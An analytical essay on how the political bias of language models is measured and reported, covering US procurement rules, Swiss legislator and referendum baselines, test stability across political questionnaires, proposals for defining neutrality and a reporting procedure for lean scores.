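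The clause also requires a contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that "materially increases" the bias of a model's output. An update that moves a model towards the national median may also move it away from the expert consensus, so the contractor needs a baseline to know whether it must report the update.

Companies worried more about unpredictable contracts. The Association for Competitive Technology, which represents small and medium-sized firms, objected that under the June draft the government could keep its test methods secret until it was ending a contract. Its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) warned that a firm could follow a reasonable reading of the principles and still lose its contract because an agency read them differently. GSA has since capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25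 percent of the affected order.

ACT also claimed that the June draft's ban would catch virtually every model, because developers always choose their training data intentionally. That is an overstatement, since a developer can choose data for quality without intending to favour a party. But quality control and political choice are not always easy to distinguish. A developer that excludes a conservative website as unreliable may see this as quality control, while the site's readers see it as political, much as Musk objects to Wikipedia's choice of sources.

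Many contractors have no control over such choices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that firms building products on other companies' models generally can't "guarantee model neutrality" (CGP (2026)). Palantir, a software company that offers customers other developers' models, asked GSA to withdraw the June proposal, as Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports.

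The Pentagon's rules face similar complaints. In *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, Lyskawa (2026) reported in November that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had raised a more basic problem with Hegseth's January demand for objective models, asking what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. An intelligence analyst may have to judge those intentions before there is enough evidence to be sure of them.

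The administration can reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that the order directs OMB to avoid over-prescription and give vendors latitude, and that a precise passing score would have required the government to define the political centre. People who fear political pressure should like that even less. But without a published standard, each official can apply a different one, or choose a test after seeing which models it would fail. ACT's proposal would reduce that risk without imposing one centre on every agency. The government would describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract and not change them afterwards, so an agency would have to commit to a baseline before testing the model.

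## How much does the result change with the baseline?

An agency that had to commit to a baseline before testing a model would want to know how much its choice could affect the result. Few studies show this, because most use a single baseline. Barmettler, however, compared models with Swiss legislators, parties and voters.

### Legislators, parties and voters in Switzerland

Barmettler started with Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates complete so that voters can find the ones they agree with. It has 75 policy questions, such as whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes" score 0, 25, 75 and 100. He compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament.

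The models stood to the left of the legislators' average and very close together. On the main left-right dimension, members of the same party differed from one another more than the models did in four of the six largest parties. The models came from developers in five countries, but neither the developer's country nor whether the model's weights were public predicted where the model stood.

Barmettler then tested nine leading models on 48 Swiss national referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. He gave them the summary from the official booklet that explains each proposal to citizens before the vote, and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, which left eight models.

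Across the eight models, the correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and a model's agreement with each party averaged -0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. A correlation of -1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right, and +1 that it rose with every step.

Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte ("the Centre"), so the second figure does not mean that the models had moved to the right. A correlation poorly describes a pattern that peaks in the middle. With only six parties to rank, none of the individual correlations on the referendums was statistically significant. The evidence for a change between the two instruments is stronger, because the correlation rose for all eight models.

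Agreement with the voters varied much more between models. GPT-5.4 matched the result in 97.9 percent of the referendums, and Grok 4.20 matched it in 60.4 percent. GPT-5.4 matched 12 of the 13 closest results, and Grok matched seven.

Grok's low score is weak evidence of a left or right lean, because the model answered yes to only three of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate (91 and 94 percent). The published figures imply that voters rejected 26 proposals, so a model that always answered no would have matched 54 percent of the results.

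### What else changed?

Barmettler changed the questions as well as the baseline, so his results don't support the conclusion that the models are left-wing compared with politicians but centrist compared with voters. The figures of -0.77 and +0.34 both measure agreement with the same six parties. The first uses legislators' own answers and the second uses the parties' official voting recommendations, so the shift between them doesn't compare politicians with voters.

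The answer scale changed too. On Smartvote, Barmettler calculated agreement as:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to ten questions and a party answers "rather no" to all ten. The model has 75 percent agreement with the party, although they are on opposite sides of every question. In a referendum, the same answers would count as zero agreement.

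| Party (invented) | Party's answers | Agreement on the four-point scale | Agreement counting only yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 "rather yes", 5 "rather no" | 88% | 50% |
| Firm | 6 "yes", 4 "no" | 74% | 60% |

The moderate party is closer to the model on one scale and the firm party is closer on the other, so Barmettler's argument that a change of scale can't reverse the left-right pattern is too strong as a general claim. In this case, though, the effect of the scale should have worked against his finding. The four-point scale favours parties with moderate answers, yet the centrist parties did relatively better on the yes-or-no votes.

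A more likely explanation is that some models tend to reject new proposals. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than the others, so a model with this tendency will disagree with them more, whatever its political leaning. Grok and Mistral, two of only eight models, clearly had this tendency.

The models may also have learned the referendum results in training, which Barmettler considers the most serious problem for the comparison with voters. He checked whether they matched a smaller share of results in referendums held after their release. Cohere's Command A matched 80 percent of earlier results and 75 percent of later ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 percent of earlier results and 62.5 percent of later ones. Neither drop was statistically significant, but each model was tested on only eight later referendums, so a single referendum could change its score by 12.5 percentage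 points.

Knowing who won partly determines which party a model will match, though Barmettler thinks it doesn't and that memory therefore can't explain the agreement with centrist parties. A model that copied the results would agree most with the parties that won most often, and in Switzerland those are usually in the centre.

The replication of the *Washington Post*'s test avoided this kind of confounding by removing one restriction at a time. The equivalent here would be to ask legislators, voters and models the same questions with the same answer options. Any difference between a model's bias score measured against legislators and its score measured against voters would then come from the baseline.

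### What survives a change of baseline

A bias score is a model's position minus a baseline, so choosing another baseline on the same scale shifts every model's score by the same amount. The example below uses three invented models, with negative numbers representing the political left.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Closest to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | -5 | -2 | +1 | |
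| Bias from a baseline of 0 | -5 | -2 | +1 | C, then B, then A |
| Bias from a baseline of -3 | -2 | +1 | +4 | B, then A, then C |
| Bias from a baseline of -6 | +1 | +4 | +7 | A, then B, then C |

In every row, A is three points to the left of B, and B is three points to the left of C. But each model is the "least biased" under one of the baselines, so each model's developer could truthfully advertise it as the most neutral.

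Two models swap places in a ranking of neutrality when the baseline crosses the point halfway between them. For A and B, that point is -3.5. Anyone sure that the right baseline lies between -3 and 0 can therefore say that B is less biased than A. They can also say that A leans left and C leans right, since both models are outside that range, but not which way B leans, because B is inside it.

None of this holds if the questions change along with the baseline. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with members of Congress on 1,221 bills, with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases, and with voters on 46 survey questions. Most models looked fairly moderate compared with the justices and strikingly liberal compared with the voters. The order of the models changed too. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was among the most conservative models in the comparison with Congress and among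 the most liberal in the comparison with voters. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The researchers told the models to answer as a legislator, a judge or a voter, so the roles as well as the questions may have contributed to these changes.

### How stable are the differences between models?

A ranking of models is useful only if repeating the test gives the same ranking. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models three political orientation tests (the Political Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values) with ten different introductions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition". The choice of model accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in scores on eight of the nine axes, and for 73 percent on the authority axis of SapplyValues. The wording never accounted for more than about 2 percent.

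The published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between models would still account for about 96 percent of the variation on the economic axis of the Political Compass without Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok alone could have produced a high percentage, because it scored +3.0 while the other six models scored between -2.5 and -6.3.

The finding is limited because the team changed only the introduction, not the propositions, and models had to choose from fixed options. Röttger and colleagues, whose work supplied the ten introductions, found that rewording the introduction could shift scores significantly, as could letting models write freely. Models with similar scores may also change order even when results for the whole group are stable. When Sakhawat and colleagues ran the tests ten times on a larger set of 26 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were less than 0.1 points apart on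 economics, but Gemini's score typically varied by 0.7 points.

Grok 4's results show that a model can keep its rank across tests even when the direction of its lean changes. Of the 26 models, it was the furthest right on economics on all three tests.

| Test | Centre of the economic axis | Grok 4 | Next model to its left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass (higher is further right) | 0 | -0.4 | -1.4 |
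| SapplyValues (higher is further right) | 0 | +1.5 | -0.5 |
| 8Values (lower is further right) | 50 | 47.8 | 55.8 |

Grok 4 was slightly left of centre on the Political Compass and right of centre on the other two tests. On the Political Compass and 8Values, its distance from the centre was about as small as the variation between runs, so "near the centre" would be the fairest description. Someone using only one test could have called it left-leaning or right-leaning, depending on the test.

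The tests' results correlated strongly on economics (about 0.91) but less on social questions. The social axis of the Political Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, had almost no correlation (0.03) with the authority axis of SapplyValues. It correlated much more strongly with the SapplyValues measure of cultural progressivism. Two axes with similar names may therefore measure different things.

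A stable difference on a questionnaire may also have little effect on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant relationship between models' test scores and their errors in labelling the slant of news articles, and Barmettler found none between models' positions on Smartvote and the direction of their referendum votes. One study tested 26 models and the other eight, so both could have missed a moderate relationship.

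### Is a neutral model impossible?

If every baseline gives a different answer, it may seem that no model could be neutral, a conclusion Fisher and colleagues defend. They deny that the middle of the spectrum is neutral, and argue that even if a model were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. They also note that people choose the training data and rate the answers, and can pass their biases to the model. A model's answers also vary at random, so one that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

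They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Applies to | Technique | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse to answer | Withholds information people may need |
| One answer | Give related facts without answering | Can confuse users, or seem to endorse the current situation |
| One answer | Present all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
| One answer | Label the answer's bias | The bias is still there |
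| A whole model | Treat all users and topics alike | Rules out useful personalisation |
| A whole model | Reflect each user's views | Can reinforce those views |
| A whole model | Publish the model's leanings | Can influence users even when they know about them |
| All available models | Offer models with different leanings | Users may get contradictory answers |

The list is useful, but the techniques don't all approximate the same thing. A model can't give everyone the same answer and also reflect each user's views. Developers still have to decide what the model should be neutral between before choosing a technique.

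The last technique also depends on companies making politically different models. Barmettler's 66 models had nearly the same position on Smartvote despite their varied origins, so competition alone may not produce much political variety.

Fisher and colleagues tested several models against the behaviour they considered appropriate for each type of question. For 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, presented several views on 68.8 percent of the statements and avoided answering on another 16.7 percent, and both behaviours counted against it. Many people would agree that a model should support the right not to be enslaved, but a conservative who disputes the declaration's right to medical care could reasonably prefer Claude's approach. The researchers acknowledge that their choices of desired behaviour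 were subjective.

The impossibility argument is convincing against neutrality in every sense at once, but weaker against particular kinds of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues accept that some kinds may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. Similarly, a referee can't satisfy every idea of fairness but can still apply the same rule to both teams. Aldahoul and colleagues respond to the lack of a definition by avoiding the term "political bias" and reporting only where models stand relative to groups of people. This makes the comparison explicit, but a company or agency that wants to know whether a model is acceptable still has to decide which group to compare it with.

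### Equal approval from both sides

A more direct reply to Fisher and colleagues is to define neutrality in a way that researchers can test. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that the neutral answer to a controversial question is the one with "maximum equal approval". The method first discards any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other, because otherwise an answer that everybody hated would qualify. Of the answers that remain, it picks the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

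Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues that depend mainly on values. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
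| GPT-5.4, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal answer | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's normal answers were almost perfectly balanced, but on 19 of the 20 issues another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. GPT-5.4's two-paragraph answers were just as balanced and more popular with both sides. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with each side.

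This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer. But the method still needs a baseline. It counts the two sides equally even if one is much larger, and the researchers had to define the sides with a single survey question on each issue. Some participants rejected the idea of balance itself, including one who wrote that there were not two sides on school vouchers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one.

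The method is also risky for factual questions. Stray hopes that people who value accuracy will mark down inaccurate answers, but people may approve of a mistake they believe. He is unsure whether a chatbot should make the best case for a flat earth, and suggests including only significant positions, which could mean positions that many people hold. That test would exclude most flat-earth views, but not a popular error.

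### How to report a lean

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who publishes a score for political bias.

1. Separate factual questions from value questions. For factual questions, compare answers with the evidence and report how often the model is wrong when the truth favours each side. The remaining steps are for value questions.
2. Describe the test, including the model's version, the language and the permitted answers. In Barmettler's study, Mistral approved 17 percent of proposals in German and 82 percent of those it answered in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language.
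3. Name each baseline and give its population, date and weights. "The public" could mean adults or voters, and "the parties" could count equally or by seats.
4. Use several baselines on the same questions and the same scale, so that nothing else changes between them.
5. Report the model's position as well as its distance from each baseline, with a margin of error. Readers can then subtract a baseline of their own.
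6. Say whether the direction of the lean is the same under all the baselines.

In an invented example, a model scores -1.8 on a set of value questions, with a margin of error of 0.3.

| Baseline | Population, date and weights | Baseline's position | Model's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | US voters, November 2026, each counted once | -0.2 | -1.6 |
| Party midpoint | Democrats and Republicans in Congress, 2026, parties weighted equally | +0.3 | -2.1 |
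| International median | Adults in 30 countries, 2025, each person counted once | -2.6 | +0.8 |

A fair headline would be that the model is to the left of American voters and the midpoint between the American parties, but to the right of international opinion. "The model leans left" would be accurate only with "by American standards" added. If the model had scored -3.5, it would have been to the left of all three baselines, and the qualifier would have been unnecessary.

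The choice of baselines can be manipulated. A company that wanted to call its model's lean uncertain could keep adding baselines until one showed the opposite lean, and a critic could leave out any that weakened the accusation of bias. Researchers should therefore choose their baselines before they see the model's answers, and explain why each one suits the people who will use the model.
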